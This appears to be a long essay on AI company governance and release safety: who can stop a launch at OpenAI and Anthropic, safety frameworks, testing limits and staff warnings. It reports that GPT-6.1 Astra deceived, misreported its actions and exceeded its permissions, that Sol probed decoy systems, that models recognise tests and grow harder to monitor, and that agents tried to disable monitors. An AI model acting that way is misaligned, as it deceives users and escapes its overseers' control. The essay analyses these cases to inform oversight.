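OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves open who chooses which cases reach them. A committee also can't stop a release if it learns about it too late, as happened to OpenAI's directors with the test in India.

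Outside assessors could also give the committee information. OpenAI signed agreements with four in November 2026, but Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they do not get the employee-level access Altman had promised.

It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever used its strongest power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025, citing confidentiality. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and quotes its head of safety systems, without mentioning the committee.

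### Anthropic's trust and its founders

After Altman's removal, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, told TheWrap that she could imagine it happening (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

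Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how a special class of shares, Class T, lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

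Anthropic's seven co-founders are a second centre of power, according to its share prospectus of 26 October 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company they own holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found no such share in Anthropic's first confidential draft, which left control with the trust.

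Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four of the seven can outvote all other shareholders combined. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

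The trust elects four of the seven directors, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of them, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on it. If the three directors elected by the founders want to launch a model and the trust's three other directors want to wait, the outcome depends on the director whom the trust could not have appointed without the committee's consent.

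| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elect and remove most of the directors, subject to consent for one seat | Dismiss the chief executive |
| A majority of the board | Dismiss the chief executive or stop a release | Prevent the trust from replacing its directors |
| Any four founders | Outvote other shareholders on general matters | Remove the trust's directors or dissolve the trust |
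| All seven founders | Agree to dissolve the trust | Complete the dissolution without a majority vote of shareholders |
| Public shareholders | Vote with one vote per share, or sell | Outvote the founders or the trust |

Sharma explains that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on the risk assessment and release plan. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee them, but ordinary releases do not go to the trust.

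The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its model adds relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. The trust's veto is important here because "a rival will do it anyway" is among the easiest excuses for a company to believe. In other cases the trust would have to act through its directors. It could replace them, and they could then dismiss the chief executive, but this would probably take much longer than a launch.

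### Purpose before profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company warns investors that this may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a further warning that the company's decisions may conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

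The duty to balance these interests legally protects directors who put safety first but doesn't require them to do so. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could accept a $200 million loss to delay a dangerous model, but they could also decide that launching it serves humanity better.

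Outsiders would find it difficult to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma reports that investors can sue to enforce them only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year beforehand and throughout the case. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to be in the dispute.

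### The critics and the company's case

In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a fight over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. He worries that founders and employees could unite against the trustees and neutralise their power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that founders and employees could overrule the trust together. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

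The trust's membership partly supports his view. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in 2026. Trustees with that experience may judge directors well, but they would need independent technical advice to dispute a safety test.

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that their votes protect it from market pressure. Without the Class F share, shareholders who wanted faster launches could try to elect directors who agreed with them. The seven founders also share this power, and any one of them can block the trust's dissolution by siding with the trustees. These are substantial protections against impatient investors, but they are weaker if the founders themselves want to launch. Pressure can also come from inside a company, as in 2023, when staff and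 executives were among those who reversed the OpenAI board's decision, along with investors.

### What the listing changed

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, public investors gained a stake but no practical way to outvote the founders or the trust. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirms that both kept their special shares. The listing affected the finances of the people who make and influence decisions more than it affected control of the company.

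NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each. A delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost each founder at least $1 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal loss but would leave less for their charities.

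The timing of a delay would also matter to employees, who could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day but face restrictions on many of their remaining shares for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027. If Anthropic announced a costly delay that April, many staff would see their wealth fall shortly before they could sell most of it. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in November 2023, when they were waiting for a share sale. Anthropic's employees also get a special class of voting shares, which Reuters' *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. In a dispute over the trust, they might be able to vote rather than having to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did.

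### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's head can advise against a launch or hold back his own team's work, but he reports to Google's chief executive. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra voting rights that give them slightly more than half of all votes, so together they can replace the directors.

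Meta's AI lab answers to Mark Zuckerberg, who is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of shareholder votes. According to The Legal 500, shareholders have gone to Delaware's Court of Chancery to challenge a plan to preserve his control. xAI's business is now a subsidiary of SpaceX, whose chief executive is Elon Musk. Reuters reports that SpaceX's share listing concentrated power in his hands.

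The founders of Meta and xAI have enough control that shareholders cannot remove them for delaying a model, even by a year. But if the founder wants to launch, the safety team has nobody inside the company to appeal to. Anthropic and OpenAI have bodies that could oppose their chief executives, though neither company has publicly shown that such a body can stop a release.

### Four questions to ask about a refusal

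A reader can test any company's claim that someone can stop a release by asking who has said no, what they said no to, what was lost as a result, and whether the decision held.

| Who said no | To what | At what cost | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | The Challenger launch | A delay for NASA, their main customer for the boosters | No, their managers reversed it the same night |
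| Four OpenAI directors, 2023 | Altman staying as chief executive | Most of the staff and an $86 billion share deal, if they had persisted | No, he returned after five days |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The general release of Mythos | Much of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate | Yes, for about four months |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The business it would have brought in | Yes, as of mid-November |

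Neither company reversed its 2026 decision to withhold a model, which counts in their favour. But Amodei and Altman were both calling for a slower pace that year, and there is no public sign that either wanted to launch the model his company withheld. Stronger evidence would be a case where a safety body stopped a release the chief executive wanted, with the date, the reason and the names of the people who refused.

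## Setting conditions for release and testing whether they are met

A safety lead who refuses a release the day before launch is in a much stronger position if the company agreed months earlier on what would justify a refusal. Safety frameworks are supposed to record such agreements. Many frameworks consist of "if-then commitments": if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the company will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it.

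The full procedure has nine steps. The company names the harms it is worried about, sets capability thresholds, and states which safeguards each threshold requires. It tests the model, tests the safeguards, and writes a safety case. Then it decides whether to release the model, widens access in stages, and follows a plan made in advance for withdrawing it. A company in a hurry can skimp on any of these steps, often without breaking any rule.

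### Why the conditions come before the results

Suppose a company decides before testing that its filter must block 95% of harmful requests, and the filter blocks 91%. The company has to improve the filter or argue openly for an exception. If it had set no figure, someone would have pointed out that the last filter blocked only 80%, and everyone might sincerely have agreed that 91% was good enough.

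Repeating a test until the model passes can weaken a release condition. If a dangerous model has a one in five chance of passing a noisy test, and the team reruns the test after each failure, the model has an almost 50% chance of passing within three runs. The company should therefore decide beforehand how many runs it will do and how it will combine the results.

A company can also change the rule itself. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the model's weights. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but when a company changes a requirement a week before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is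 correcting a mistake or avoiding a requirement it couldn't meet.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defends early and imperfect commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company tries out, finds fault with and improves. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, and he doubts there is that much time. He suggests that critics should worry less about missing justifications and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle open questions.

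This is a good reason to revise frameworks, but a weak reason to revise them during a launch. A company could keep most of the benefit by applying stricter rules immediately and waiting until the next model to apply looser ones.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This makes breaking a promise more serious, but it also gives companies another reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

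### Naming the harms and setting thresholds

A company can't test for a harm it hasn't thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a developer has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A hurried team tends to copy the previous model's list, which works badly if the new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as work alone for several days.

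Most frameworks concentrate on a few catastrophic harms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the frameworks most often covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Those of the three leading American developers differed in what they covered and in how they defined the danger. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

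| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | CBRN weapons, automated AI research, cyber operations | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Lower threshold for weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them | Gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with having no generative AI |
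| Higher threshold for weapons | Substantially improves a moderately resourced state programme | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | None quoted by METR |

Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, calls harms that fall outside companies' lists of risks to test for "orphan risks" in The Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. These lists can differ between companies. Google DeepMind's framework includes manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own in April 2025 and dealt with it through other policies. A short list can be reasonable, because a company that tests for forty harms in four weeks will test for most of them badly. But if a harm is not on the list, no test result about it can stop a release.

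The choice of baseline affects how much added risk a threshold allows. OpenAI compares its models with the tools people had in 2021, before chatbots were widespread. Suppose a company instead compared each model with the previous one, and set the threshold at a rise of three percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. Five models in a row could each add two points, raising the attacker's chance by ten points in total, without any of them crossing the threshold.

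Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" still require judgment from the people applying them. xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely more on numerical benchmarks, which are harder to dispute. But a benchmark measures danger only indirectly, since a model that answers difficult biology questions may be no help in a laboratory, and one that answers them poorly may still be useful there.

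Thresholds also fail when a company underestimates its model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the research model involved in the breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. It would be safer to apply the stronger safeguards to every new model until tests justified removing them.

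### What each threshold requires

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level in a listed area needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release it. Critical means the model opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

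The April 2025 edition did not specify the safeguards for Critical. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had worked out a standard. This was better than having no rule, but it meant OpenAI would have to write the standard while holding back a valuable model, when the pressure to make the standard easy is greatest.

A company can define a release requirement by the safeguard it will install or by the result that safeguard must achieve. "The model will have a filter" is easy to satisfy with a bad filter. "Skilled attackers given 200 hours will not obtain a complete answer" is harder to satisfy and also specifies what to test. A hurried company will often choose the first kind of requirement, or accept a promise to finish the safeguard after launch.

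Safeguards can also take substantial computing power to run. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a model needs and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone will be tempted to switch off a safeguard like this for a single run, so the framework should name the person who can allow that.

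All twelve companies in METR's count described safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development.

### Testing time as a resource

Testing takes skilled people, computing power and weeks of work, and time usually runs short first. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months in the past. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder.

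Automation saves time on tests that a computer can mark. It saves much less when a biologist has to judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory, or when testers have to invent a new attack. The Financial Times also reported complaints that companies tested earlier versions of their models rather than the versions they released. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical. That may often be true, but the company can only know it by testing the final version too.

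Testers also need to give the model the same advantages its users would give it. Drawing out everything a model can do is called elicitation, and METR found that seven of the twelve companies had committed to it. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) explains that elicitation had become harder because developers had learned to improve a model's answers by running it many times. A test that allows the model one attempt will underestimate the danger from a criminal who can run it a thousand times.

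OpenAI's public position changed in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, its vice-president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that staff whose training runs did not meet the new requirements would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This states the company's priorities more clearly than "a good balance". Outsiders could check whether OpenAI keeps to this position if it published, for each model, how many days testers had with the released version and which planned tests they did not finish.

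### Why finding nothing proves little

A search that finds no danger is reassuring only if it would probably have found any danger that existed. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that testers would need four weeks on average to find it. A one-week search would have only a 22% chance of finding the ability if the model has it. If that search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 20% to about 16%. After eight weeks of finding nothing, it falls to about 3%. Teams that searched for one week and for eight weeks could both truthfully report that they found no evidence of danger, so such a report means little unless it also gives the length of the search.

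Small samples cause a similar problem. If a safeguard holds in all 300 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a service that receives a million such requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

More testing time doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though less accurately than people could. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hide anything. But suppose half of the original 20% risk comes from dangers that would never appear in a test. After eight weeks without a finding, the remaining risk is about 12% instead of 3%, and further testing of the same kind could not reduce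 it below 11%.

A company can try to make tests harder for a model to recognise. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 on OpenAI's safety process, describes how the company replays records of real programming work to see how a new model would have behaved. OpenAI also measures monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning and actions. Cheating is easier to catch when the model writes down its intention to cheat.

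That approach may be becoming less effective. In the post Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, OpenAI acknowledged that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. For this reason, the company wants the requirements for passing the next capability threshold to focus on monitorability. If monitors can no longer follow what a model is doing, even a long clean record is weaker evidence of how it behaves.

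### Testing the safeguards

The safeguards need their own tests, run by people trying to defeat them, because a safeguard that nobody has attacked has not been shown to work. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attacks by specialist teams, and that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to disable the monitors.

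The most commonly reported figure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests a model turns down. Kumari also describes a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, which argued that refusal rates and single-question tests may reveal little about how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a request but comply after a user has reworded it several times or gradually changed the subject. Long conversations take longer to test and are harder to score automatically, so a team short of time is likely to leave them out.

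Testers should also count how often a safeguard blocks legitimate work, because a filter that refuses every request stops all misuse but is useless. If staff discover only after launch that a filter blocks too much, angry customers will press them to loosen it quickly, and the changes may also let more attacks through.

### Writing the safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator must make the argument, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to proceed, as it should have been the night before the Challenger launch.

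For a hosted AI model, a company might claim that release will not meaningfully help anyone carry out a major cyberattack. It can support this claim by showing that the model lacks the ability to give such help, or that safeguards would stop people from using that ability. Once the model has the ability, the company can rely only on the safeguards. The company should also state what would prove its argument wrong. For example, if the argument assumes that attackers cannot get past the filter in long conversations, a single successful attempt should lead the company to reconsider the release.

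A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review and found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with such a long record was safe anyway. An AI company that starts writing its case after announcing the launch date risks the same mistake. One precaution is to give a second team the evidence and a fixed period to argue against the release.

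### OpenAI's three-stage review

In a post on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said it now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next. The table combines that post with details from 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on | What must happen before the next stage |
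|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and monitorability, and filters against cyber and biological misuse |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages and the company's source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
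| External deployment | Whatever its users connect it to | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse | No further stage |

The review before internal deployment is notable because frameworks have mostly focused on release, although a model can do harm inside the company first. OpenAI treats moving a model out of isolation as a large increase in danger, because the model's actions can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

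OpenAI also introduced safety cases and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It conceded that "these requirements slow the pace of model releases", a useful admission given that it had described short testing times as a good balance the year before. It did not say how much releases had slowed, so the delay could have been two days or two months.

A company could still rush such a process by approving a model on condition that staff finish certain tests later. Conditional approval is reasonable for a limited release, where the missing test might need real users, but it is much harder to defend when that test would have determined whether to release the model.

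### When a rival has weaker safeguards

All three leading American developers allow themselves to relax their requirements in response to what other companies do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

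In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

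These clauses, like the argument that a rival will release anyway, make more sense for misuse than for accidents, yet none of the three is limited to misuse. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its rival also sets a low standard, because if the rival has no safeguards, OpenAI could keep the promise and still not be careful enough.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

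Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help no one if the company stopped training models while competitors continued. On this view, a pause would let less careful developers take the lead, and Anthropic could no longer study the most advanced models. The company could also argue that a promise it no longer intended to keep was worthless, and that it was more honest to admit this.

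Chris Painter of METR read an early draft and welcomed some of it, but he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows a little with each model without ever setting off an alarm. This can happen when a company relies on a general judgment about risk, because it has no fixed threshold at which it must stop and explain itself.

Both arguments have force, but the new condition is also weak because a company loses least by pausing when it is far ahead. Anthropic has therefore kept the commitment mainly for the situation in which it needs one least. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic has since delayed work, including the training of its next model, so it has sometimes been more cautious than its policy requires. However, outsiders can't hold the company to precautions it hasn't promised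 to take.

### Widening access and planning a withdrawal

In a staged release, each stage has to be large and long enough to reveal the problem the company is looking for. Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's files in one session out of 10,000. If 500 testers use it ten times each, there is only a 39% chance that any of them will see this happen. With 50,000 sessions, the chance is over 99%. A company that opens access to everybody after 500 testers report no problems for a week has learned little from the staged release.

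The choice of early users also determines what the company can learn. Screened security experts are good at finding faults and noticing when a filter blocks legitimate work. The company learns little from them about how criminals would use the system, because the screening is designed to keep criminals out. To learn this, the company needs to hire people to attack the system before launch and monitor its use closely afterwards.

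OpenAI restricts access both as a step before wider release and as a lasting safeguard. Its Daybreak programme offers approved defenders stronger cyber abilities, and the company screens users of Rosalind, its life sciences model. This fits the earlier suggestion that a company can release a model for some uses and delay it for others, as long as the screening works.

Before launch, while no customers rely on the model, a company also needs to set the conditions for pulling it back. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a scheme from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which the company studies how its model could cause harm and then chooses triggers, such as unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse. Staff monitor the model for these triggers and follow a written plan when one occurs.

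A usable trigger for withdrawal would specify a number, a deadline and a person. For example, if two independent testers get a complete attack plan past the filter, the security lead on duty switches off the cyber features within four hours, and nobody restores them until the repaired filter has passed the original test. The company should also keep the previous model running so that customers can switch back to it. If nobody has rehearsed the plan, or if it would cut off every customer at once, withdrawal will be so disruptive that managers will look for reasons to avoid it.

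### Late system cards

A system card lets outsiders see some of the evidence behind a release, but only if the company publishes it in time. In 2025, Google and xAI both published cards late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short first model card for it about three weeks later. Google explained that the early version was experimental, but that label made little difference to the risk because the public could already use the model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card on 20 August, six weeks later.

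Practice is now more formal. California's law requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, including summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of any outside testing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would not by itself deter a company that expects to earn $50 million for each week it launches earlier. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must also give regulators a report on each of their most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to meet both sets of rules. OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have to check which document a claim of compliance refers to.

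OpenAI's three-stage process also includes a system card for frontier models. Publishing the card on launch day is much better than publishing it six weeks late, but outsiders still have no chance to object before the release. Customers may also be using the model before anyone has finished reading the card.

### Two decisions in 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised that government agencies and independent organisations would test the model before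 deployment.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. Given suitable tools, the model could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September.

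Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and released a more restricted version to a wider public. Altman had given his reason for a general release in August. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) quotes him as rejecting the strategy of keeping "powerful models to a chosen few".

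The published evidence was encouraging. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the models with decoy systems they had no permission to access. Sol tried to get into them in 56% of tests run without the usual safeguards, while Astra kept to its task.

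The company ran these tests itself, and the improvement over Sol doesn't establish whether Astra was safe enough. The share of prohibited requests that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If a successful request to Astra could do more than five times as much damage as one to Sol, the expected harm would still have risen. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can ban a user who keeps trying, so the figure only illustrates how repeated attempts could get past a model that refuses more than 90% of prohibited requests.

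By contrast, OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and, without checking back, went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

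Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. This helps explain the failure, since training a model not to give up may also teach it not to stop and ask.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
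| Main danger | People could misuse its cyber abilities, or it could attack systems without permission | It exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions |
| Decision | Released from 3 September with restricted cyber features | October release shelved on 28 September |
| Public evidence | Its Critical rating, refusal rates, decoy tests and a safety summary on release day | Descriptions of the failures from OpenAI and press interviews |
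| What outsiders could not check | Which refusal rate would have been too low | The scores, the pass mark and how far the model fell short |

The available safeguards can explain why OpenAI released Astra, the model with the more alarming rating, and withheld the other. OpenAI could use filters and access limits to keep most users from Astra's cyber abilities. Those measures would not have worked for a model that misreports its ordinary work, because every customer who gave it a task would have been exposed to the misreporting.

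Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably also cost OpenAI less than holding back GPT-6 Astra for several more months would have. Customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra, which was very capable, so the company lost only the gain from the upgrade. A longer delay to GPT-6 Astra would have tested its commitment much more.

Outsiders could not confirm for either decision that OpenAI had fixed its conditions in advance. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework 16 days before releasing a model that had reached the framework's highest level. The changes it described were stricter, which counts in its favour, but the April 2025 edition had set no pass mark for refusals, so outsiders could not tell whether 91.5% was well above an existing standard or had been adopted as the standard afterwards. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had not publicly defined "the bar". Publishing a pass mark before testing would solve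 this, although for some cyber tests the company might have to share it only with outside evaluators to avoid helping attackers.

OpenAI intends to keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the root cause of the failures and reward the correct behaviour in further training. This could fix the problem, or it could teach the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests it failed. To tell which has happened, OpenAI will need new tests that played no part in the training, and time to write them.

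## Hearing staff warnings and responding when safeguards fail

Some dangers become known only because an employee notices something that the tests were not designed to detect. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers who feared serious damage asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but they went through their own department instead of the mission's official channel. A senior manager cancelled the request when she could not find out who needed the pictures. One engineer wrote an email arguing for the request but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

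### How a warning should travel

An employee with a warning would normally tell her manager first. But her manager may have promised a launch date that the warning could delay, so she also needs a way to take it directly to someone who can stop the work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers its own staff such a route. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that includes someone from a list she proposed then reviews it, and she can appeal the outcome.

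Anonymity gives some protection from reprisal, but in a team of six the manager can often guess who complained. A company that wants a just culture can also have someone outside the team check what has happened to the pay and job of each person who gave a warning in the past year.

Managers can also block a warning by never answering it, so each warning needs a deadline for a reply. The US State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats object to policy, and the department normally aims to reply in full within 30 to 60 working days. An AI company about to launch a model would need to reply within days, and if it can't reply before the launch date, it should delay the launch until it has.

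The company should record each warning in the employee's own words, along with their evidence, the decision, the reasons for it and who made it. This record makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew. It also helps staff notice when two teams have reported parts of the same problem that didn't look serious separately.

Most warnings will be wrong or minor, and a company can't stop work for each one. It could pause only for those that would mean severe harm if correct, and investigate the rest while work continues.

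### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's exit terms

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 after failing to persuade the company from inside. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time". His co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his departure a few days earlier. On the day Leike explained his resignation, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would move its work into other research groups.

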